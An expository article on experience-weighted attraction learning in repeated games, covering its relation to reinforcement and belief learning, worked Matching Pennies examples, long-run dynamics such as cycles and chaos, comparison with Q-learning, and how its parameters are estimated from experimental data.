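# Experience-weighted attraction learning and where it leads in repeated games

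## Games, learning rules and the prediction problem

Experience-weighted attraction learning, or EWA, is a rule for how players change their behaviour when they play the same game many times. Camerer and Ho (1999) proposed it in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* as a general form that includes two older accounts of learning. Each player keeps a score, or attraction, for every action, updates the scores after each round using what the actions earned or would have earned, and picks high-scoring actions more often. Economists fit the rule to laboratory data. Theorists study its long-run behaviour, because the play of those who follow it does not always converge.

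### Games and equilibrium

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. In Matching Pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. Each cell below gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

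| | Column shows Heads | Column shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows Heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row shows Tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A player who always shows Heads uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. If Row shows Heads with probability x and Column shows Heads with probability y, Row expects 2y − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2y from Tails. For example, if Column shows Heads 60% of the time, Row expects +0.2 from Heads and −0.2 from Tails.

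In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell the loser would have won by showing the other side. Its only equilibrium is x = y = 1/2, where both actions earn each player zero on average, so neither can gain by switching.

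The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not specify how players would reach one. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium* that rationality does not guarantee equilibrium play, even when all the players know that all of them are rational. Where a game has several equilibria, the players must also happen to expect the same one. Yet in experiments, play after many rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the opening round. This is the main reason to think that equilibrium, where it appears, comes from learning.

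### Two older accounts of learning

Reinforcement learning is the idea that people repeat actions that have given them good payoffs. In a simple version that Fudenberg and Levine describe, a player keeps a score for each action, adds the payoff received to the score of the action just played, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its score. Payoffs have to be positive for this to work, so we add 2 to every payoff in Matching Pennies, making a win worth 3 and a loss worth 1. Suppose Row starts with a score of 1 for each side. If Row shows Heads and wins, the scores become 4 for Heads and 1 for Tails, and Row shows Heads next time with probability 0.8. If Row shows Heads and loses, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probability of Heads still rises, to two thirds. The score for Tails stays at 1, even though Tails would have won that round.

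Belief learning starts from a forecast of the opponent's play. In its classic form, fictitious play, the player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays the best response to it. If Column has shown Heads six times and Tails four times, Row estimates y = 0.6 and shows Heads. Players may also give old rounds less weight than recent ones. At the extreme they respond only to the opponent's last move, which produces a loop in Matching Pennies. From (Heads, Heads), Column switches to Tails, Row follows, Column goes back to Heads, and Row follows again, so after four rounds the players are back where they began.

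The two accounts require different information. A reinforcement learner needs only the payoffs he or she actually receives. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioral Economics*, notes that the rule ignores how the game is structured and would apply equally to people unaware that they were playing a game. A player using fictitious play must know his or her own payoff table and see what the opponent did. Neither learner needs to know the opponent's payoffs.

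Reinforcement learning and belief learning are closely related. Fudenberg and Levine observe that a belief learner needs to know only what each action would have earned against the opponent's move, not the move itself. For an action not taken, this is the forgone payoff, and the two kinds of learning can be compared directly by how they weigh it. Camerer, Ho and Chong note that reinforcement theories give all the weight to received payoffs, while belief theories implicitly weigh forgone and received payoffs equally. EWA has a parameter, delta, that ranges between these two cases.

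Which account describes people better depends on the setting. Crawford thinks the evidence suggests that reinforcement fits well in simple games with mixed equilibria, and tends to fit best when subjects know little about the game. It often does badly when there are many actions to choose from, because it adjusts far too slowly. Fudenberg and Levine are more cautious and cite work finding that experimental data have little power to tell learning models apart.

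Both accounts also assume short-sighted players, who react to the past and never try to influence an opponent's future behaviour. That is reasonable when people meet a new opponent each round, but less so when pairs are fixed. Crawford describes a coordination experiment in which 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the most efficient equilibrium, with clear signs that some subjects were deliberately teaching their partners.

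### Logit choice

Fictitious play has an awkward feature. If Column's record moves from 49% Heads to 51%, Row jumps from always showing Tails to always showing Heads. Most modern learning models, EWA included, replace the jump with a smooth curve. The usual one is the logit formula, which gives action i the probability

P(i) = exp(βQ_i) / Σ_j exp(βQ_j),

where Q_i is the attraction of action i, the sum runs over all the player's actions, and beta (β), the intensity of choice, sets how strongly differences in attraction shift the probabilities.

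If two actions have attractions 1 and 0, a player with β = 1 chooses the first with probability e/(e + 1) = 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. At β = 5 the probability is 148.4/149.4, or about 0.993. At β = 0 the player ignores the attractions and chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the action with the highest attraction approaches 1.

Exponentials are always positive, so the formula allows negative attractions and the Matching Pennies payoffs need no adjustment. Because β multiplies the attractions, its value can only be interpreted together with the units of the payoffs. An estimate of β = 1 for payoffs in dollars describes the same behaviour as β = 0.01 for payoffs in cents.

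Logit players never quite best-respond, so they may stop adjusting at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Depending on how they score their actions, that state may be a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player's choices are a logit response to the others' actual choices. In Matching Pennies, the Nash and quantal response equilibria coincide at x = y = 1/2 because the payoffs are symmetric.

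### Settling, cycling and chaos

In a game with two players and two actions each, the pair (x, y) is a point in a square whose corners are the pairs of pure strategies. In the simplest case, a learning rule maps the current point to the next one, and applying it repeatedly traces a path through the square.

A rest point is a point that the learning rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if players who start close to it stay close and return to it. Suppose a small disturbance pushes play 0.1 away from a rest point. If each round shrinks the gap by a tenth, about 0.035 is left after ten rounds. If each round widens the gap by a tenth, it reaches about 0.26 after ten rounds. The rest point still exists in the second case, but we should not expect to find players there.

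When a game has several stable rest points, the starting point affects which one play reaches. Crawford works through Battle of the Sexes, in which men and women want to meet at the same event but disagree about whether it should be the fights or the ballet. If the choice with the higher payoff spreads within each group, everyone ends up at the fights when the share of men and the share of women initially choosing the fights add up to more than one, and at the ballet when they add up to less than one.

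Play can also settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop that paths from nearby starting points approach and then repeat. There is some evidence of cycling in people. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, randomly paired laboratory subjects for repeated rounds and found persistent cycles in the population's choices, whereas Nash equilibrium implies random play without cycles.

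Chaos is bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny differences in the starting point grow. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found it in rock-paper-scissors. They simulated two reinforcement learners whose strategies change smoothly, and gave one player a small payoff for ties at the other's expense. With ties worth nothing, every path they computed was regular. With ties worth 0.25, three of the five starting points for which they list detailed results gave chaotic paths, and with ties worth 0.5, four did. In one of the chaotic cases at 0.25, the gap between neighbouring paths grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 20 units of time. Forecasting that pair's play far ahead would require impossibly exact knowledge of their starting strategies.

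Chaos has several formal definitions. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, use Li and Yorke's, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely often.

Average play can converge to an equilibrium even when the players' behavior does not. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which two players using fictitious play each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. With certain initial beliefs, both play A, then both play B, and they keep alternating together. Each player's frequencies approach half and half, which is the game's mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium they would earn 1/2 per round on average, but here they earn 0 in every round because their actions always match.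 A claim that learning "converges" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the players' strategies converge or only the running averages of their play.

### The task

The prediction problem is this: given a game, a learning rule with its parameters and, where it matters, a starting point, say where play goes in the long run. For EWA, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, distinguish four kinds of answer:

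- a Nash equilibrium
- a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium
- a limit cycle
- chaos

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Reinforcement learners can still settle on mutual cooperation because they don't take into account what defection would have earned them.

No single prediction covers all games. EWA is an uncoupled rule, meaning that no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine report Hart and Mas-Colell's proof that uncoupled, deterministic rules in continuous time cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game if the rules stay fixed over time. Some rules that include random search avoid this kind of result, but the usual learning models have to be analyzed game by game. Pangallo and colleagues count 13 dimensions even in the smallest case, two players with two actions each: eight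 payoffs, four EWA parameters, and the choice between a deterministic and a random version of the rule.

The same problem arises when several AI systems train against one another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such training in terms of rest points, limit cycles and chaos.

### Steps or continuous time

Laboratory subjects play in rounds, so a learning rule updates in discrete steps. Theorists often let the step size shrink to zero and study the resulting differential equations, which are easier to analyse. Matching Pennies illustrates why the two versions can behave differently in the long run.

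Suppose both players add up the payoffs of both actions without forgetting, choose by the logit formula, and see each other's probabilities rather than the coin shown each round. Let u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2 be the distances from equilibrium. When these are small, one round changes u to approximately u + βv and v to approximately v − βu. This multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², by about 1 + β², because each step moves along a tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and lands slightly outside it. At β = 0.1, one trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds and leaves the players 37% further out. At β = 0.01, the trip takes about 630 rounds and leaves them 3% further out. As β approaches zero, this outward drift disappears and the players circle forever.

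That limit is the replicator dynamics, equations in which an action's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) recounts that in zero-sum games like this one, these dynamics keep a constant distance from an equilibrium of this mixed kind, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) proves that when two players learn in discrete steps from each other's actual moves, at a fixed learning rate, their strategies instead move away from equilibrium and end up pure. The continuous equations approximate learning well over any fixed stretch of time if the steps are small enough, but over an unlimited stretch the small errors add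 up.

Updating in discrete steps also allows behaviour that is impossible in continuous time. Differential equations need at least three dimensions to produce chaos, and a game with two players and two actions each has only two, x and y. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time* (2011) shows that a discrete-time version of the replicator equation can cycle or become chaotic with only two strategies.

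How far stepwise play departs from continuous-time play depends on the learning rule. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) compared three stepwise models that all approach the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks. They used a simple game in which a large population chooses between two options, and each option is worth less the more people choose it. In continuous time, play in this game always converges. A biological model of competing types also converges, however large the step. Under a model of imitation, some equilibria attract play at any step size the model allows, while others lose stability and give way to chaos. Under exponential weights, which applies the logit formula to accumulated payoffs, every equilibrium becomes unstable once the step is large enough, and chaos follows in nearly all cases. EWA belongs with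 exponential weights, which it contains as a special case.

In EWA, beta largely determines the size of each learning step. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), Galla compared the discrete-time and continuous-time versions of the learning rule for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For small beta, the discrete-time rule behaved essentially like the differential equations and spiralled in to a stable rest point. For larger beta, the two could differ sharply.

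## Writing down the rule

A player who follows EWA carries two kinds of number from one round to the next: an attraction Q_i for each action i, and a single experience weight N, which is a discounted count of past rounds. After round t the player updates N, then the attractions, then the choice probabilities for round t + 1:

N(t) = (1 − α)(1 − κ) N(t − 1) + 1

Q_i(t) = [(1 − α) N(t − 1) Q_i(t − 1) + w_i(t) π_i(t)] / N(t)

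P_i(t + 1) = exp(βQ_i(t)) / Σ_j exp(βQ_j(t))

Here π_i(t) is what action i earned in round t, or would have earned against the opponents' actual moves. The weight w_i(t) is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The four parameters are usually between 0 and 1, except β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. The player also needs starting values, N(0) and Q_i(0).

The attraction formula uses N twice. Multiplying Q_i(t − 1) by N(t − 1) undoes the previous round's division and recovers the running total behind the old attraction. The player then multiplies that total by 1 − α, adds the new payoff, and divides by the new experience weight, N(t).

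An action in EWA can be a whole plan for playing a repeated game. Pangallo and colleagues cite work by Galla in which players use EWA to choose among three plans for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat. The payoffs of these plans against one another define a new game, and the rule applies to that game unchanged.

### What each parameter does

The memory loss α sets how quickly past payoffs lose weight. A payoff from s rounds ago counts (1 − α)^s as much as one just received, so at α = 0.2 it keeps about a third of its weight after five rounds and a tenth after ten. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, offer two interpretations: players may forget, or they may notice that the environment is changing and deliberately discard old information, as firms scrap equipment sooner when technology changes quickly.

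The weight δ applies only to actions the player did not take. Camerer and colleagues connect it with imagination and regret, and with how reliable the player's information about forgone payoffs is. They also suggest, "very roughly", that learning splices together two mental processes. One automatically reinforces whatever the player just did, and in the other, which is slower, the player considers whether something else would have done better. In that picture δ is the strength of the slower process. When players don't know their forgone payoffs exactly, a modeller has to use a proxy, such as the average of the possible values.

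The parameter κ controls how large attractions can grow. If an action earns 1 in every round and α = 0.2, then at κ = 0 its attraction is an average and approaches 1. The attraction approaches 3 at κ = 0.5 and 1/α = 5 at κ = 1, where payoffs accumulate. Larger attractions also differ more from one another, so at the same β, a player with a higher κ locks in more sharply on the better action. Camerer and colleagues liken low κ to exploring an environment and high κ to exploiting existing knowledge.

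Apart from its starting value, the experience weight N depends only on α and κ. It approaches 1/[1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)], usually within a few rounds. With α = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and N(0) = 1, it goes from 1 to 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62, approaching 1.67. The exception is α = κ = 0, where N rises by one each round without limit and each new payoff moves the attractions less than the one before. When κ = 1, N equals 1 from the first update onwards.

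N(0) measures how firmly the player holds the initial attractions. Camerer and colleagues set it to 1, since it makes little difference to how well the rule fits data. For N to rise over time, N(0) has to lie below the long-run value just given. (The bound printed in their chapter has a plus sign where this one has a minus, and their own choice of N(0) = 1 would fail it.)

A finite intensity of choice β, or payoff sensitivity, keeps a player from always taking the best-scoring action, but it may not be a defect that experience or selection would remove. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* studies numerically how payoff sensitivity evolves under four special cases of EWA, and in each case it finds games where sensitivity settles at a finite value. These tend to be games with several equilibria, where a less sensitive player can end up at the equilibrium he or she prefers.

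### Translating the notations

Camerer and Ho wrote the rule with two separate decay rates, φ for attractions and ρ for experience. Later work replaced ρ with φ(1 − κ), which makes it easier to see how the rule changes from one special case to another. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) uses that version with 1 − α in place of φ.

| Quantity | Symbol | Camerer and Ho | Camerer and colleagues | Galla and Farmer |
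|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Q | A | A | Q |
| Share of the old attraction kept | 1 − α | φ | φ | φ, then 1 − α |
| Discount on experience | (1 − α)(1 − κ) | ρ | φ(1 − κ) | φ(1 − κ) |
| Averaging or accumulating | κ | 1 − ρ/φ | κ | κ |
| Weight on forgone payoffs | δ | δ | δ | δ |
| Experience weight | N | N | N | 𝒩 |
| Intensity of choice | β | λ | λ | β |
| Choice probability | P | P | P | x |

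Galla and Farmer write the number of actions available to each player as a plain N, which is easy to confuse with the symbol for the experience weight.

Anyone who copies the attraction formula from a later paper should check its denominator. Galla and Farmer divide by the old experience weight instead of the updated one. This doesn't affect their results, because they study only the case where the experience weight N is constant, but it would matter if N kept growing. With α = κ = 0 and N(0) = 1, Camerer and Ho's formula weights all past payoffs equally, while Galla and Farmer's gives a payoff from round 1 a hundred times the weight of one from round 100. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025), which uses a variant of EWA as a benchmark for language-model players, omits the final "+ 1" from the denominator, so the formula as printed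 divides by zero at κ = 1.

### Three rounds of Matching Pennies

Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff from every payoff before applying the rule, so that none is negative. In Matching Pennies a win is then worth 2 and a loss 0. Suppose Row has α = 0.2, β = 1 and κ = 1, so that N stays at 1, and both attractions start at 0. Row shows Heads three times. Column shows Tails, Tails, Heads, so Row loses twice and then wins.

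With δ = 0, the two losses add nothing to Heads and Row ignores what Tails would have earned, so both attractions are still 0 after two rounds. The win in round 3 adds 2 to Heads.

With δ = 1, Row credits Tails with the 2 it would have earned in round 1. In round 2 its attraction shrinks to 1.6 and gains another 2, making 3.6. In round 3 Tails would have lost, so its attraction shrinks to 2.88, while that of Heads goes from 0 to 2.

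| After round | Q for Heads, Tails (δ = 0) | Chance of Heads next (δ = 0) | Q for Heads, Tails (δ = 1) | Chance of Heads next (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0, 2 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0, 3.6 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.881 | 2, 2.88 | 0.293 |

After the same three rounds, one version of Row strongly favours Heads and the other favours Tails. With δ = 1 the attractions depend only on Column's moves, so the last two columns of the table would be the same whatever Row had shown. The comparison is therefore fair even though the δ = 1 player had only a 2.7% chance of showing Heads in round 3.

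The table starts from the δ = 1 player and changes one parameter at a time to show what each contributes. It gives the position after round 3. When κ = 0, this position depends on the starting value N(0) = 1.

| Change | Q for Heads | Q for Tails | Chance of Heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0.2, β = 1, δ = 1, κ = 1) | 2 | 2.88 | 0.293 |
| δ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.636 |
| δ = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
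| α = 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.119 |
| α = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| κ = 0 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.426 |
| β = 2 | 2 | 2.88 | 0.147 |

The rows for δ = 0 and α = 1 agree by coincidence, because the δ = 0 player never noticed that Tails would have won, while the α = 1 player noticed but then forgot. The row for δ = 0.5 illustrates Crawford's remark that EWA is much more than a linear combination of the models it contains. Averaging the predictions for δ = 0 and δ = 1 would give 0.587, but the rule gives 0.636.

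For any δ below 1, the zero point of the payoffs is part of the model, and an estimate of δ is hard to interpret without it. If Row keeps the original payoffs of +1 and −1, then with δ = 0 and the same history, the attraction of Heads goes to −1, then −1.8, then −0.44, while that of Tails stays at 0. The chance of Heads next is 0.392, compared with 0.881 under the rescaled payoffs. With δ = 1 the chance is 0.293 under either scaling, because adding a constant to every payoff raises all the attractions equally and the logit formula depends only on their differences. In the ±1 version of this game, δ has no effect that β could not reproduce, since a player with δ = 1 behaves exactly like one with δ = 0 and twice the β.

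### Why forgone payoffs amount to beliefs

The attraction formula has no term for what a player expects the opponent to do. But Camerer and Ho gave a short proof that when δ = 1 and κ = 0, the attractions equal the expected payoffs of a player who forecasts the opponent's play.

Let a belief learner keep a weight W_j for each move j that the opponent can make. (With several opponents, j stands for a combination of their moves.) After each round the learner multiplies every weight by 1 − α and adds 1 to the weight of the move just seen. The forecast probability of move j is W_j/T, where T is the sum of the weights. Since the weights shrink by a common factor and one of them gains 1,

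T(t) = (1 − α) T(t − 1) + 1.

With κ = 0, this is the update for N. So if N(0) = T(0), then N and T are equal in every round.

Write π(i, j) for the payoff to action i against move j. The expected payoff of action i is E_i = Σ_j π(i, j) W_j / T. Multiply by T and insert the rule for the weights:

T(t) E_i(t) = (1 − α) T(t − 1) E_i(t − 1) + π_i(t).

The last term is the payoff of action i against the move the opponent actually made, whether or not the player took action i. Now set δ = 1 in the attraction formula and multiply by N(t):

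N(t) Q_i(t) = (1 − α) N(t − 1) Q_i(t − 1) + π_i(t).

The two lines are the same recursion, and N = T. If Q_i and E_i agree at the start, they agree for ever.

The Matching Pennies history above provides a check. A belief learner with α = 0.2 starts with a weight of 0.5 on each of Column's moves, so both expected payoffs equal 1.

| After round | Column showed | Weight on Heads | Weight on Tails | Total T | Forecast of Heads | Expected payoff of Heads |
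|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | Tails | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 2 | Tails | 0.32 | 2.12 | 2.44 | 0.131 | 0.262 |
| 3 | Heads | 1.256 | 1.696 | 2.952 | 0.425 | 0.851 |

An EWA player with δ = 1, κ = 0, N(0) = 1 and both attractions starting at 1 never computes a forecast. In round 3, this player multiplies the old attraction of 0.262 by 0.8 × 2.44, adds 2 and divides by 2.952 to get 0.851.

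To meet the condition on starting values, N(0) must equal the total weight of the prior belief, and the initial attractions must all be expected payoffs under that same belief. In this game, no belief can make the expected payoff of Heads exceed that of Tails by more than 2, so a player who starts with attractions of 3 and 0 is not a belief learner at the outset. The condition is a little looser for predicting choices, because adding a constant to all the initial attractions makes no difference. For example, a player who starts at 0 and 0 makes the same choices as one who starts at 1 and 1.

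When the condition fails, the discrepancy fades over time. Subtracting one recursion from the other shows that a fraction (1 − α)^t N(0)/N(t) of the initial discrepancy remains after t rounds. With α = 0.2 and N(0) = 1, about 2% remains after ten rounds. With α = 0, the fraction is N(0)/(N(0) + t), or 9% after ten rounds if N(0) = 1, and this decay is slow enough to matter in a short experiment.

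The same algebra applies when κ is above 0. The recursion for N(t)Q_i(t) doesn't contain κ, so N(t)Q_i(t) = T(t)E_i(t) still holds if it held at the start. Each attraction is then the expected payoff multiplied by T/N, and the player chooses like a belief learner whose intensity of choice is βT/N instead of β. At κ = 1 and α = 0.2, T/N rises towards 5. So δ = 1 makes an EWA player a belief learner, while κ determines how sharply the player responds to those beliefs and whether that sharpness changes over the rounds.

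Camerer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement and belief learning, long treated as fundamentally different, are both kinds of reinforcement. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) describes belief learning as reinforcement learning in which the players sample every action at each step.

### The special cases

Several well-known learning rules correspond to particular parameter values. In the table, β = ∞ means the player always takes the action with the highest attraction.

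| Learning rule | δ | κ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | 1 | any | finite |
| Average reinforcement | 0 | 0 | any | finite |
| Best response to the last move (Cournot) | 1 | any | 1 | ∞ |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 | ∞ |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 1 | 0 | 0 | finite |
| Weighted stochastic fictitious play | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 | finite |

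The belief rules follow from the equivalence above. When α = 0, the weights W_j are counts of the opponent's moves plus the prior, which is fictitious play. When α is between 0 and 1, recent moves count more than older ones. When α = 1, only the last move counts, which is Cournot learning, and κ has no effect because it appears only in the product (1 − α)(1 − κ). Camerer and colleagues place Cournot learning at κ = 0, but Pangallo and colleagues correctly note that any κ gives the same rule.

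EWA does not contain every reinforcement rule. Because it uses logit choice, it excludes the simple version in which players choose actions in proportion to their scores. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) adds that EWA does not reduce to the Bush-Mosteller rule, an older model in which payoffs adjust the choice probabilities directly.

N counts every round, including those in which the player did something else, so an action's "average reinforcement" is not its average payoff when played. Suppose α = κ = δ = 0 and the starting values carry negligible weight. Over 100 rounds, a player takes one action 10 times, earning 2 each time, and another action 90 times, earning 1 each time. The first action has an attraction of 0.2 and the second 0.9, so the player prefers the action that pays less because they have taken it more often.

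EWA produces the replicator dynamics only in a limit, which Pangallo and colleagues reach by letting β shrink to zero with α = 0, δ = 1 and κ above 0. Direction learning, in which players move towards whatever would have been the best response, is less closely related to EWA. Camerer and colleagues show that it can arise from EWA when players don't know their forgone payoffs, provided they assume that payoffs rise steadily towards the best response and reinforce actions near the one they chose more strongly than distant ones.

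### Comparison with Q-learning

Q-learning is a method from machine learning in which an agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. In a repeated game whose players ignore history there is only one situation, so the agent needs just one number per action. This is stateless Q-learning. The agent updates the action it took by

Q_i(t) = Q_i(t − 1) + α[π_i(t) − Q_i(t − 1)]

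and leaves the others alone. It often chooses by the logit formula, too, with a temperature that is the inverse of β. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) treats attractions in EWA as the equivalent of these Q-values.

When κ = 0 and δ = 0, and N has settled at its long-run value of 1/α, EWA updates the attraction of the chosen action exactly as Q-learning does, with the memory loss α as the learning rate. The attraction of an action not chosen changes from Q_i to (1 − α)Q_i, whereas Q-learning leaves it unchanged.

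The difference between EWA and Q-learning grows quickly with repeated play. Let Heads and Tails both have an attraction of 1, with α = 0.2 and β = 5, and suppose that a player shows Heads five times and earns 1 each time. Under Q-learning both values are still 1 and the player is indifferent. Under EWA the attraction of Tails has fallen to 0.33, and the chance of showing Tails next is about 3%. If both attractions instead start at −1 and every payoff is −1, the attraction of Tails rises to −0.33 and its chance to 97%. The attractions of unchosen actions drift towards zero in EWA, so players keep repeating the same action when payoffs are positive and keep switching when payoffs are negative. Q-learning produces neither effect because it leaves the values of unchosen actions unchanged. A prediction made for one kind of learner can therefore fail for the other, even if both use the same α and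 β.

Under EWA with δ = 0, unchosen actions keep their scores in the long run only when α = 0 and κ > 0, because N then settles at 1/κ and stops diluting them. When α = κ = 0, N grows without limit and keeps diluting them.

When the players observe all their payoffs and update every action, the two rules come together. With δ = 1 and κ = 0 the attraction formula rearranges to

Q_i(t) = Q_i(t − 1) + [π_i(t) − Q_i(t − 1)]/N(t),

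which is Q-learning with a learning rate of 1/N(t). If N(0) = 1/α the rate is α from the start and the rules coincide exactly. If N(0) = 1 and α = 0.2, the rate begins at 0.56 and falls towards 0.2, so the EWA player learns faster in the early rounds.

If δ = 1 and κ = 1, then N = 1 and the attractions are 1/α times the Q-learning values, provided they start in that ratio. An EWA player with these parameters and intensity of choice β therefore makes the same choices as a Q-learner with intensity β/α.

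## Setting the parameters from data

To predict play with EWA, a modeller needs values for α, β, δ and κ. For human players, modellers estimate these by fitting the rule round by round to choices recorded in experiments.

### Fitting the rule to recorded choices

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The modeller picks candidate parameter values, runs the rule through a player's actual history, and notes the probability it gave to each action the player went on to take. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all players n and rounds t:

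L = Π_n Π_t P_n(t),

where P_n(t) is the probability that the rule gave to player n's actual choice in round t. The estimates are the values that make L largest. Since L is tiny in any long experiment, modellers work with its logarithm, which is negative and lies closer to zero when the fit is better.

In the previous section's example, Row played Heads for three rounds, with payoffs of 2 and 0, α = 0.2, β = 1 and κ = 1. At δ = 1, the rule gave Row's choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.119 and 0.027, for a log-likelihood of −6.45. The log-likelihood is −3.96 at δ = 0.5 and −2.08 at δ = 0, where the rule gave each choice a probability of 0.5. Of the three values, δ = 0 fits best, but a model in which Row tosses a fair coin fits equally well. Three rounds are far too few to tell a reinforcement learner from someone choosing at random.

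Each probability in the product depends on the real history up to that round, including the opponents' real moves. Maximum likelihood therefore tests how well the rule predicts one step ahead. A rule can do this well and still be inaccurate when used to simulate a whole path of play without the real history.

A model with more parameters always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as any of its special cases. To allow for this, modellers can subtract a penalty from the measure of fit for each extra parameter, or they can estimate on a calibration sample and then predict a holdout sample with the estimates frozen. Holding back the later rounds tests whether the estimates keep working as the same people gain experience, while holding back some of the people tests whether the estimates carry over to other people.

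### What the experiments gave

Camerer and Ho used three data sets: constant-sum games with mixed equilibria, a coordination game in which payoffs depend on the group's median choice, and a beauty contest. In a beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. Camerer and Ho fitted the rule to part of the data and used it to predict the rest.

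Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so forgone payoffs got about half the weight of received ones. Their estimates of φ were about 0.8 to 1, which puts α between about 0 and 0.2. Their estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to φ, which corresponds to κ from 1 down to 0 in the notation used here. They generally rejected both the reinforcement and the belief special cases in favour of EWA, although belief models did better in some of the constant-sum games. In the working-paper version, they add that reinforcement models often beat belief models on the calibration data but then did worse out of sample.

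Later fits to more games did not narrow the range much. Camerer and colleagues plotted the estimates of α, δ and κ from 20 data sets as points in a cube whose corners and edges include the special cases. The points are scattered around the cube, whereas they would gather in one corner if the older theory at that corner described people in general. Many of the games with mixed equilibria do lie near average reinforcement, where δ and κ are both low. Galla and Farmer report that κ ranges from 0.15 to 0.99 and δ from 0 to 0.94 across games, and conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether players use forgone payoffs. Their own analysis fixes both parameters at 1, just above the top of each range.

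From pooled data they also take a ratio α/β of about 0.03, and suggest that real play in non-zero-sum games may lie in or near the chaotic region. They warn that the ratio varies considerably from game to game and that players in the experiments had only a few actions to choose from.

This ratio, like β, depends on the units of the payoffs, and it describes sensitivity only if payoffs accumulate. With α = 0.1, β = 3.3 and δ = 1, an action that always earns 1 more than another eventually has an exponent in the logit formula that is 33 higher if κ = 1, but only 3.3 higher if κ = 0.

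### Self-tuning EWA

If the parameters differ so much between games, estimates from old games are a poor guide to a new one. Ho, Camerer and Chong (2007), in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, responded by fixing some parameters at plausible values and replacing others with functions of the player's experience, which leaves only β to estimate. The formulas below follow the version in Camerer and colleagues' chapter.

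The central quantity is a surprise index. For each move j that the opponent can make, let h_j(t) be the share of all rounds so far in which the opponent has made it, and let r_j(t) be 1 for the move just made and 0 for the others. Then

S(t) = Σ_j [h_j(t) − r_j(t)]², and α(t) = S(t)/2.

An opponent who always repeats the same move causes no surprise, so the player forgets nothing. If the opponent shows Heads nine times and then Tails, h is 0.9 for Heads and 0.1 for Tails, S = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and α jumps to 0.81. If the opponent keeps showing Tails, α falls to about 0.2 by round 20. The same switch after only one round of Heads gives α = 0.25. A switch after a longer unbroken run is more surprising, so the player discards more of the past.

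Players often learn quickly in the first rounds, when the index is still low. To allow for this, Camerer and colleagues start α at 0.5 and blend in the computed values, using [0.5 + (t − 1)α(t)]/t in round t.

In a game that has only mixed equilibria, the opponent's moves are expected to vary, so the recent history r covers the last W rounds, where W is the smallest number of actions that any Nash strategy uses. In Matching Pennies, W = 2. After Column plays Tails, Tails, Heads, the shares of Heads and Tails are 1/3 and 2/3 over all three rounds and 1/2 each over the last two, so α is only 0.03 before smoothing.

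The same W enters the weight on forgone payoffs:

δ(t) = [1 − α(t)]/W.

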